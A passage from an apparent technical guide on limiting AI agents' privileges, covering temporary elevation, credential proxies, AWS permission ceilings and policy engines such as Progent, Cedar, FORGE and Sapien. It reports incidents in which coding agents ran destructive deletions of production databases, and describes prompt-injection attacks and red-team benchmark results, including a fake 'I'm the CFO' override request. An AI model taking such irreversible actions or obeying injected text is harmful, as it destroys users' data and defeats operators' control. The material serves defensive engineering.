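Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes one such system. An administrator creates an entitlement, which sets who may request elevation, which roles they can get, the maximum duration, and whether approval is required. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* describes the next steps. The agent's software requests the role for 3,600 seconds and gives a justification if the entitlement requires one. A request that needs approval expires if nobody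 decides within 24 hours. If the request succeeds, Google adds the role to the project's permissions with an end time, and removes it when that time comes. The agent can give the role back early, and an administrator can revoke it.

Removal takes time because permission changes have to spread through Google's systems. Administrators should know the delay before relying on revocation in an emergency. Google also warns that its system may not work as expected if another tool edits the same permission entries. Microsoft's equivalent service adds and removes a role within seconds, according to *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. Microsoft lets administrators set the maximum duration of an activation from one to 24 hours.

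Temporary elevation shortens the time during which a mistake or a theft can do the most damage, but the agent has all of the role's powers while the role is active. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-hour grant would have left plenty of time for it.

Approval is optional in Google's system, and the documentation suggests letting agents elevate themselves for automated tasks. If the system grants every request, the agent has standing access in practice, and it can get the role just as easily when it is following an injected instruction as when it is doing its job. The company still gets a log entry for each elevation, and an idle agent holds no role, but nothing checks whether a given elevation is justified. Requiring a written justification doesn't fix this, because a language model can write a plausible one.

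Google also lets other software approve requests, for example by checking that a maintenance ticket exists. This check restricts the agent as long as the agent cannot open the ticket itself. The later section on human sign-off covers approval by a person. NIST observes that just-in-time access is not yet in general use, even among organizations with modern access controls.

Short-lived tokens work on the same principle as temporary roles. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a copy that turns up in a log the next day is useless. But many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new access tokens without making the user log in again. If the refresh token is in the agent's environment, anyone who steals it can keep renewing access. Thakker calls a refresh token kept there a long-lived secret by another name. It belongs outside the agent's environment,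 in a component that fetches short-lived tokens for the agent.

### Credential proxies

A credential proxy adds the credential to each of an agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never holds it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its guide to deploying Claude Code securely. The agent sends a request without a credential to a proxy outside its environment, which can check the destination against a list of allowed addresses, add the credential, forward the request and log it. In *Caging the Agents*, a small program running alongside each agent does this and also limits the rate and size of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot steal the credentials.

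A proxy cannot insert a key into an ordinary encrypted connection between the agent and a service, because the data passing through it is scrambled. Anthropic describes two workarounds. One is to give the agent a tool that passes its request to a program outside the agent's environment, which then makes the authenticated call. The other is to have the proxy decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again, which works only if the agent's machine trusts the proxy's certificate.

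In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's combined vault and proxy with 16 checks from inside the environment where an agent's code runs. All 16 came out as expected. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no credential. The researchers did not find the credential in environment variables, the usual credential files, or replies from three services that return whatever they receive. A call to OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error, so the proxy had not sent the GitHub credential to an unrelated service.

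One connection, to an economic data service, failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The failure exposed no secret. The test was small and did not cover redirects or an allowed destination that an attacker controls.

The test also measured only whether the secret stayed hidden, not what an agent could do through the proxy. Kenney and colleagues estimate that the product reduces this second risk much less. On their scale, which runs up to 25, the danger from secrets pasted into prompts falls from 25 to 4 with the product in place, while the danger from a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are the developers' own judgement, but the difference makes sense because a key that permits deletion still permits it when a proxy holds the key.

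Thakker calls a proxy that adds a credential to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", because any agent that can reach it can use every key it holds. If several agents share one credential behind the proxy, the service's logs do not show which agent made a request.

The PocketOS case shows why a list of allowed addresses may not be enough. Railway's API receives requests at a single address, and the body of each request names the operation. An address check therefore can't distinguish a request to add a domain from a request to delete a volume. A proxy would have had to read the body and compare the operation with a list of permitted ones. Similarly, the invoice agent's proxy should forward a payment of up to $500 but refuse a request to change the cap, even if the company's key is valid for both.

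*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) builds a proxy of this kind, which it calls a broker, in about 160 lines of code. Each agent gets a short-lived signed token that lists what it may do and works only for that agent. For every tool call, the broker checks that the signature is valid, the token hasn't been revoked, the right agent is presenting it, and the call is within the token's restrictions. No model takes part in the decision. The broker blocked four attacks that succeeded against a standard agent setup: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges and a compromised sub-agent. These four scenarios were designed for the paper, so the result doesn't show how often the broker would stop attacks in general. Even an attacker who completely controls an agent can use only the permissions granted to that agent, which limits the damage.

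### Session recording

PAM systems for human administrators often send each session through a gateway that stores the commands and their output. The equivalent for an agent is a log of every command and tool call. Thakker wants each entry to include the agent's identity and the task that triggered the command.

A company needs a record of what an agent does with elevated access, as well as a log of when it had that access. Google's audit log can show that an agent was a database administrator from two until three o'clock, why it asked for the role, who approved it and which resources the agent could reach. To learn which tables the agent deleted, the company also needs a record of the agent's requests to the database.

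That record should come from the proxy or the receiving service. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. Railway's record of the request is better evidence because it shows which token the request used and which volume it deleted.

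Recording a session prevents harm only if a person or program is watching and can end the session in time. It helps mainly with repairing damage and finding out whether the agent did anything else. The recordings also need protection, because they can contain the secrets that the vault is meant to keep out of files. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies and signed links, and keeping the connection name, the policy decision and an identifier that links related entries.

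### Permission ceilings

Elevation and proxies both depend on somebody configuring them sensibly. A permission ceiling limits the damage when a local administrator makes a mistake, or when an agent is using that administrator's account. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes the version in Amazon's cloud. A company usually divides its cloud resources among several member accounts, which a central management account oversees. A service control policy, set centrally, states the most that anyone in a member account may do. For example, a company could attach this one to the account with its production databases:

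```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot"],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The policy denies deleting a database or a stored snapshot of one. It grants no permissions itself, so a user in the account can perform an action only if this policy permits it and another policy grants it. Even if an administrator of the member account gives an agent full administrative rights, the deletion will still fail. The policy also applies to the account's root user, its most powerful login. Before a planned deletion, somebody with authority over the central policy has to lift the rule.

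AWS also has a ceiling for individual users and roles, called a permissions boundary. When a service control policy and a permissions boundary both apply, the policy, the boundary and a granted permission must all allow the action. Permissions combine by the same kind of intersection when an agent acts for a user.

Permissions boundaries let a company delegate administration without losing control of it. In the example in AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create user accounts only if he attaches a boundary she has written. If he leaves it out, AWS refuses to create the account. He cannot edit the boundary or remove it from the new user or himself. The same arrangement would suit an agent that sets up accounts for other agents.

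In an AWS example, Zhang has no access to the company's file storage, but María lets him create users who have it. AWS says she is therefore in effect trusting him with the storage too. Likewise, an operator judging what an agent can reach has to include any access the agent could give to an account it creates.

Ceilings have exceptions that matter in practice:

- Service control policies do not apply to the management account, so an agent with credentials for that account has no such ceiling.
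- They do not limit service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act in an account.
- They do not limit outsiders. If a storage folder's own policy admits a user from another organization, the owner's ceiling has no effect on that user.
- A boundary may not block access that a resource's own policy grants directly to a user. In María's example, a new user can read a stored secret in this way, because her boundary never mentions secrets. If the boundary explicitly denied that operation, the denial would hold.

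The last exception is a reason to deny the most dangerous operations explicitly instead of just leaving them off the list of permitted ones. A mistake in a ceiling can also lock staff out of services they need, so AWS advises testing on a few accounts first. A ceiling can only use the distinctions that the cloud service makes, so it can block the deletion of databases but can't single out changes to a database that are a bad idea.

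### Proposing a change and applying it

Agents are useful for infrastructure work because they can prepare changes quickly, and preparing a change requires little authority. Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying changes. An agent can write and preview a change, but applying it requires the same review and automated pipeline as a human engineer's change.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to double the storage of the company's invoice database. The company manages its infrastructure with Terraform. Terraform reads files that describe the desired infrastructure, compares them with a record of what exists, called the state file, and makes the necessary changes.

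1. The agent changes the storage figure on its own branch, a separate copy of the files. Its credential can read the cloud account but not change anything there.
2. It runs Terraform's plan command, which lists the changes without making them. The plan contains one database to modify and nothing to delete.
3. It opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the main files. The version control system does not let the agent merge it.
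4. The pipeline, which runs on a separate machine, produces its own plan from the proposed files. A script rejects any plan that deletes a database, and an engineer reviews what remains.
5. After the engineer approves, the pipeline applies that same plan with a short-lived credential that the agent cannot obtain.

If the agent had proposed deleting the database, the script in step 4 would have stopped it, and the agent could not have deleted the database directly with its own credential. The pipeline has to apply the plan the engineer reviewed, because a new plan could contain different changes if the infrastructure has changed since then.

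This separation moves the privileged credential from the agent to the pipeline, so the pipeline needs protection. Companies often keep the pipeline's configuration in the same repository as the infrastructure files. An agent that could edit and merge that configuration could remove the script. Thakker's rules prohibit coding agents from changing their own policy and configuration, and he wants version control to enforce branch protection so that it does not depend on the agent's software. The reviewer can also miss a harmful change in a long plan.

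In an earlier deletion, one agent did both jobs. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how alexeyondata lost a course platform holding two and a half years of student work in February 2026. He had moved to a new computer, left Terraform's state file on the old one, and let Claude Code run Terraform. With no record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began creating duplicates. While the agent was cleaning these up, he copied the old files to the new computer. The agent put the old state file in place, so Terraform's record now listed the production system. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one at a time.

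The explanation seemed logical to him, and he let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the database a day later. He had reviewed the agent's description of the command but not a list of what it would delete, which would have included the production database.

Agents no longer run commands on his infrastructure. He reads each plan and applies it himself, doing the job a pipeline would otherwise do. He also moved the state file to shared storage, created backups that Terraform does not manage, and set up a nightly job that restores a backup and checks that the database works. He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that a command can switch it off. An agent using his credentials could run that command and then delete the protected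 resources, unless a limit set from outside the account denied the deletion itself.

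## Checking each tool call against a written policy

Narrow credentials and permission ceilings determine which operations an agent can use. They rarely distinguish between two uses of the same operation, such as paying Hale Paper $430 and paying a stranger $48,000. An operator can make that distinction by checking every tool call, including its arguments, against a written policy before the call runs.

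### From request to decision

Suppose the invoice agent's model outputs `pay_invoice(supplier="Hale Paper", amount=430)`. The check then takes five steps:

1. Software intercepts the call, either at a gateway between the agent and its tools or through a hook, a function that the agent's harness runs before each tool call. The payment does not start until the check returns a decision.
2. The software parses the arguments. It confirms that every required field is present and has the right type, for example that the amount is a number.
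3. It attaches the caller and the context. The caller's identity comes from the access token and the time from the system clock, so the model cannot alter either.
4. It compares the call with the rules in the policy.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for sign-off, and logs the decision. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason as text and can try something else.

Checking a tool call against a written policy adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time, for a hook-based design called the Open Agent Passport.

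Leaving aside the daily cap, the company's invoice policy needs three rules:

```
forbid  pay_invoice  when amount > 5000
hold    pay_invoice  when amount > 500 and supplier in approved_suppliers
allow   pay_invoice  when amount > 0 and supplier in approved_suppliers
```

The software checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. The $430 payment matches neither of the top two rules but does match the third, because the amount is positive and Hale Paper is on the approved list, so the payment goes out. If the agent misreads $480.00 as $48,000, the call matches the top rule and the software refuses it.

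### Default refusals and explicit prohibitions

A payment of $430 to "Hale Papers", which is not on the approved list, matches none of the three rules, and neither does a payment of −$430. The software refuses both because it refuses anything the policy does not allow. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and it means the policy's author doesn't have to predict every bad call.

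The default of refusing calls also has to hold when the check fails. The Open Agent Passport refuses calls if its authorization service is unavailable, but operators can reverse this during development. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a Microsoft policy tool that refuses calls matching no rule, but the tool can be set to "proceed" when an error occurs. If an operator leaves such a setting on in production, calls can go through unchecked during an outage.

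Explicit prohibitions are still useful in a policy that refuses by default, because someone might later add a permission that is too broad. For example, someone in purchasing might add a rule that allows any payment to a regular supplier. Unless prohibitions always override permissions, that rule would accidentally remove the $5,000 limit for those suppliers. The same precedence makes an emergency stop simple. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives a single rule that forbids every action by every caller and overrides all existing permissions.

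A badly written prohibition can block legitimate work. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The two rules together block all refunds to gold customers.

### Prompts compared with enforced rules

A simpler option is to list the permitted tools in the prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared this with a proxy that enforces the same restriction. The proxy gives each agent a role, such as analytics, and each tool a category. It removes tools outside the agent's categories from the list the model receives, then checks again when a call arrives, in case the model names a tool that wasn't on the list.

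Uppala drew on a registry of 507 tools to write 200 tasks that try to get a model to use a forbidden tool. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and the rest began with a harmless step. In one task, a user tells an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO", and asks it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

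| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt named every permitted tool and forbade all others, which Uppala considers the strongest practical version of this defence. It still failed to block up to 37% of the attempts. However, Uppala tested only one wording, and two of the three models are small.

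The main test also required the models to call a tool, so they could not decline. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the prompt in place, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of these, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the 200 adversarial tasks, so the results don't give a corrected failure rate, but Haiku's would probably be below 11.5% if it were free to decline.

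The proxy's 0% follows from its design and would be the same for any model, because a model cannot successfully call a tool that the proxy both hides and refuses to run. The figure holds only if, as the paper assumes, whoever issues the agents' identity tokens is trustworthy, nobody has tampered with the tool registry, and the agent does not pass work to another agent with broader permissions. The proxy also checks only role and category, not the arguments of a call, so an agent with the payments role could still call the refund tool for $5,000.

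Uchibeke's evidence comes from a public contest run by APort, a company Uchibeke founded. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost everything, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model declined to request a transfer, since the software refused only five requests. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

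However, the paper describes the policy at the hardest level as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, which no transfer could satisfy. Participants persuaded the model in several sessions, but the software still refused the resulting calls, so persuading the model did not change the software's decision. The contest does not show how well a policy separates good payments from bad ones, which the invoice policy has to do. The paper also specifies a "hold" decision that the software did not yet implement.

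### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job. A general assistant is harder to restrict, because it needs to send email when the user asks it to write to Alice but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and ordinary code to enforce it.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The software checks rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and refuses a call that matches no rule. The rule also determines whether the software responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message. In the experiments, the software returned a message, so the agent could continue with the rest of the task.

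In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. From the request, it is clear only that the agent must find the email, so the first policy allows a single kind of search, with Alice's address and the subject line fixed. To complete the list, the agent must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the chat service Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack details and post a message. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

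One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy-writing model reads it too, and may propose giving the agent permission to send email.

Progent handles this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing that *P* refuses:

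*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change is an expansion. To tell the two kinds of change apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P*′ would allow and *P* would refuse. If it finds none, Progent applies the change automatically; otherwise, the change needs approval.

Suppose the current rule allows payments of up to $500 to Hale Paper. Lowering the limit to $430 narrows the rule. Allowing up to $100 to any approved supplier expands it, despite the lower amount, because it would permit a $50 payment to another supplier.

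The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property the paper calls monotonic confinement. But the solver only compares the new policy with the old one, so it can't detect a first policy that allows more than the user wants. An injected instruction could also cause the policy-writing model to remove a permission the agent needs, and Progent would apply the change automatically. The task might then fail, though the attacker would gain no new access.

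Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that place injected instructions in the results of tool calls. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran the agents and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

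In those runs, the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote and the code that enforced them. Different approval settings on AgentDojo separate the contributions:

| Setting | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
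| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly lower than with every expansion approved |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

So most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could control. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve a malicious recipient, and the 0% depends on that assumption. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make, but the later section on human sign-off describes how people handle such requests in practice.

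The researchers also tried three attacks designed with the defence in mind, including injected text asking for the policy to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones.

Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so Shi and colleagues removed two such AgentDojo attacks from their results. Both steered the agent towards a different but real hotel, which a booking tool would usually accept too.

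### Cedar and Datalog

Progent has its own rule format. Two other systems use general-purpose policy languages, which differ mainly in what a rule can refer to.

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS. It is the basis of AgentCore Policy, which checks calls at a gateway between agents and tools and became available to all customers in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The automatic band of the invoice policy would look roughly like this, with the gateway's name shortened:

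```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments__pay_invoice",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payments"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The role comes from the caller's token, and the amount comes from the tool call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the gateway allows the call only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. Cedar can only allow or refuse a call, so the company has to build the hold for payments above $500 outside the policy.

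Cedar policies have no loops and store nothing between calls, so decisions are fast and other software can analyse a policy mathematically before anyone uses it. AWS's analysis tool finds rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything and rules that conflict. It also compares versions of a policy, much as Progent's solver does. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only to orders above 200. The tool reports the new version as more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The new version allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused.

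The language's simplicity also limits what a rule can express. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the caller's identity and the call's input arguments as the information available to ordinary rules, although one AWS example also uses the current time. A daily cap needs another component to keep the running total.

An auditor should look for two further settings in AgentCore. The first is a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided but blocks nothing. It is useful for testing a policy on real traffic. The second lets rules use a score from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content-screening service, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates. Comparing the score with a threshold is deterministic, but the score is a judgement about the content, so such a rule is partly a model-based safeguard.

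Datalog, originally a database language, derives new facts from recorded ones. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor around it called FORGE. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule can then follow the chain of influence. This one refuses any payment that outside text may have affected:

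```
Tainted(e) :- FromOutside(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it came from outside, or if it depends on another tainted event, however many steps back. Cedar cannot follow such a chain, because it has no way to apply a rule repeatedly.

| | Cedar in AgentCore Policy | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
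| What a rule can refer to | The caller and the call's arguments | The same, plus earlier events and their influence on each other |
| No rule matches | The gateway refuses the call | The operator's chosen default applies |
| A permission and a prohibition both match | The gateway refuses the call | FORGE refuses the call |
| Analysis before use | Finds logical errors and compares versions | Finds contradictions and redundant rules, but may miss some when rules refer to themselves |

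The Datalog rule above would block every payment by the invoice agent, because every invoice comes from outside. Palumbo and colleagues measured how a similar restriction affects legitimate tasks and attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A strict policy that refused consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of legitimate tasks.

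The researchers' policy checks where each argument came from. After reading a stranger's email, the agent may still send a message if the recipient comes from the user's request or a trusted record. With this policy, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. It recovered more than half of the tasks lost under the strict policy, but the monitor still caused about a fifth of all tasks to fail.

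FORGE guarantees that an action its policy denies will not run, as long as the monitor intercepts every action the policy covers and the facts it records are accurate.

### When a model translates the rules

Many companies already have their rules in English, often hundreds of lines long, and would like a model to translate them. In AWS's AgentCore, a model can draft Cedar rules from an English description. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors such as contradictory conditions.

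These checks cannot establish that a rule means what its author intended. For example, AWS's documentation describes refunds as "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it allows only amounts below $500. The rule rejects a refund of exactly $500, and no logical analysis would report an error, because the rule is consistent.

Palumbo and colleagues tested translation more thoroughly, on an airline's customer service rules. Their process matched every English clause to a Datalog rule, had a model describe each rule without seeing the original clause, and compared the description with the clause. It also revised the policy until its decisions agreed with a model judge's on every recorded case. They ran the process five times and tried each resulting policy on 15 new customer conversations. All 15 conversations were successful with two of the policies, as they were with a policy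 written by hand, but only ten were successful with the worst policy.

Seven of the eight failures were on the same task, in which the policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. The airline asks for a covered reason only when the customer is relying on travel insurance, but some translations required a reason, or a fresh confirmation in the customer's latest message, for every cancellation. The recorded cases included no cancellation that the airline should have accepted, so the policies had agreed with the judge on all of them. The judge and the translator were also the same model, so both could misread the airline's rules in the same way.

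All seven were refusals, which customers would notice. Customers would not complain if a translation left out a prohibition. An operator should therefore test a translated policy before using it, with calls whose correct outcome is already known, including amounts exactly at each limit and payments that the policy must refuse.

### Arguments and facts

Even a correctly written rule usually tests the arguments of a tool call, and the model supplies those arguments. Suppose a fraudster obtains a genuine Hale Paper invoice for $480, changes the bank details and sends it to the company's inbox. The payment tool also takes an account number, which the earlier examples left out, so the agent produces this call:

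```
pay_invoice(supplier="Hale Paper", amount=480, account="20417731")
```

Hale Paper is an approved supplier and $480 is below the limit, so the policy allows the payment and the money goes to the fraudster. The software applies every rule correctly, but no rule covers the account number, which determines who receives the money.

The same gap can affect fields that a rule does cover. An example policy from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but it takes the order date from the tool call. If the model gives a date from last week for an order from last year, the policy allows the refund. The customer's tier, used in another AWS example, is safer because it comes from the login token, which the model cannot change.

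Amounts are ambiguous without a currency and a unit. If the tool accepts a currency code, a payment of 480 British pounds passes a rule that compares 480 with 500, although it is worth more than $500. The Open Agent Passport sets a separate limit for each currency, and its refund policy refuses currencies that are not on a list. Some payment services count in cents, so the check has to use the same unit as the service. If the policy sets a $500 limit as 50,000 cents but the service reads the number as dollars, the policy allows a payment of $50,000.

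Free text is harder to check. The Open Agent Passport's refund policy requires a reason code from an approved list, but the model chooses the code, and a valid code doesn't prove that the reason is true. Pattern matching can also miss a reason the customer gave. In the airline test, both the handwritten policy and the translations searched the customer's messages for cancellation reasons, and neither matched the wording one customer used, though the handwritten policy accepted the cancellation on other grounds. An agent could also leak confidential data through a free-text field, such as a payment reference that the recipient can read, and a rule that checks only the amount would not stop it.

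A policy also needs a rule for missing fields. Palumbo and colleagues found that when a rule checks the destination against a trusted list, a call with no destination passes because there is nothing to check. They added a rule that refuses a call if the tool has a destination field and the call omits it.

The remedy is to compare the arguments with a record that the agent cannot change. For the invoice agent, a stricter version of the automatic rule could use the company's supplier list and purchase orders:

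```
allow pay_invoice when
    currency == "USD"
    and amount > 0 and amount <= 500
    and account == suppliers[supplier].account
    and supplier == orders[order].supplier
    and amount == orders[order].amount_due
```

The software now refuses the altered invoice because the account number differs from the one on file for Hale Paper. It also refuses any call that omits the currency, account or order number. The company can go further and remove the account number from the tool. The agent would then supply only an order number, and the payment service would look up the supplier, amount and account, so the model could not enter those details incorrectly.

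Some requests identify their target only indirectly, such as "delete the largest file". The right and wrong file names both come from the same listing, so checking where a name came from is not enough. FORGE's policy therefore works out which file is largest and refuses a call that names any other. For hotels, it had no rule covering the price limit and rating that the user had specified. In three runs without the repeated user request, an attack got the agent to book an expensive hotel from the trusted catalogue on the dates the user wanted.

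A fraudster who cannot get an altered invoice past the check may target the records it relies on, for example by asking the company's staff to update Hale Paper's bank details. The company should confirm such changes through contact details it already holds. As with purchase orders, the agent must not be able to edit the supplier list.

A matching order also shows only that the company agreed to buy something; confirming that the goods arrived would take a delivery record. If the agent submits the same correct payment twice, both calls pass the rule unless the company updates the order after the first payment or the software checks what the agent has already paid.

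## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

The policy allows each of two identical payments to Hale Paper, and only a record of the first shows that the second is a mistake. Different actions can also cause harm together even when each is allowed. Suppose the company's agent may read confidential files, because it prepares payroll summaries, and may email people outside the company, because it answers suppliers. If the agent reads the payroll file and then emails a stranger, neither call breaks a rule, but the email may reveal everyone's salary.

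### Checks without memory

On Monday the agent reads an invoice and emails the supplier, Hale Paper, a question about it. On Tuesday it reads the payroll file and emails the same address. A check with no record of earlier actions receives only each email's recipient and text. It could search the text for salary figures, but the agent can reword or abbreviate them, so both emails may look harmless. A deterministic check that can't distinguish two calls has to give them the same answer. Refusing both emails would stop the agent from asking its question, while allowing both could let the salaries leave the company.

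Surapani and colleagues use an example to compare different enforcement points. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside email or allow this message. A wrapper around the email tool can restrict recipients, but it cannot distinguish this message from one the user requested. The software that runs the agent can make that distinction if it keeps a record of the earlier steps.

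A check that depends on the agent's past actions, such as the daily cap, is still deterministic if the same request with the same history always gets the same decision.

The simplest memory is a single yes-or-no fact. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives a rule that forbids sending a message after reading a file, and writes it as a machine with two states:

| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message |
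|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse |

The company would apply the rule only to confidential files, so it would need an accurate list of them. Even so, an agent that has opened the payroll file could no longer email anyone, not even to tell a supplier that a payment is late. In the FORGE experiments, a similar rule about untrusted text blocked more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

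The record of past calls needs the same protection as the policy. If it is stored in the agent's own files, the agent can erase it. If it disappears when the software restarts, the state resets to "no file read yet", even though the agent may still have the payroll figures in its saved conversation. When the record is missing, it is safer to assume that the agent has read the file.

### Sapien: a policy over sequences of calls

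A more precise rule would depend on the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes software that produces such a rule for each request and enforces it. A language model called the policy generator receives the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy, reviews it against a checklist and corrects it. This happens before the agent reads any email, web page or file, so text in them cannot influence the initial policy.

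The policy is a regular expression, a compact way to describe a set of sequences. Programmers usually apply regular expressions to characters, but Sapien applies them to tool calls:

```
read_invoice . send_email        # read an invoice, then send one email
read_invoice + read_order        # do one or the other
search_files*                    # search as often as necessary
(job_1) || (job_2)               # do both jobs, mixing their steps freely
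```

Sapien allows a proposed call only if the calls so far, followed by the proposed one, form the beginning of at least one sequence in the set. A policy can also store the result of a call under a name and use it to check the arguments of later calls. The generator writes these checks as short Python functions.

Tiffany and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include `list_transactions` and `send_money`, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. Fixing the recipient and amount in advance is impossible, because they become known only when the agent reads the transactions. A Sapien policy for this request could look roughly like this:

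```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(is_recent_sender),
           amount    = PREDICATE(is_recent_amount))
```

The `@history` part stores the transactions that the bank returns. The function `is_recent_sender` accepts a recipient only if that person sent the user money in the past week, and `is_recent_amount` accepts an amount only if it matches one of those payments. Suppose the only such payment was $40 from Ana. Sapien would decide a series of proposed calls as follows:

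| Proposed call, in order | Decision |
|---|---|
| Send Ana $40 | Refuse, because the agent has not listed the transactions |
| List the transactions | Allow, and store the result |
| Send Ana $400 | Refuse, because nobody sent $400 last week |
| Send $40 to an account named in an email | Refuse, because that account sent nothing last week |
| Send Ana $40 | Allow |
| Send Ana $40 again | Refuse, because the policy contains only one payment |

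The rule in the last row prevents a duplicate refund, but only within one task. Each policy covers a single request, so if the user repeats the request tomorrow, a new policy could allow another refund.

This version also fails when several people have paid. If Ana sent $40 and Ben sent $900, a call to send Ana $900 passes both checks, because each function receives only one argument. The operator can fix this with a narrower tool that takes a transaction number and reverses that payment, so the recipient and the amount come from the same record. Sapien would still allow a refund to either person, since the request does not identify which one the user meant. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

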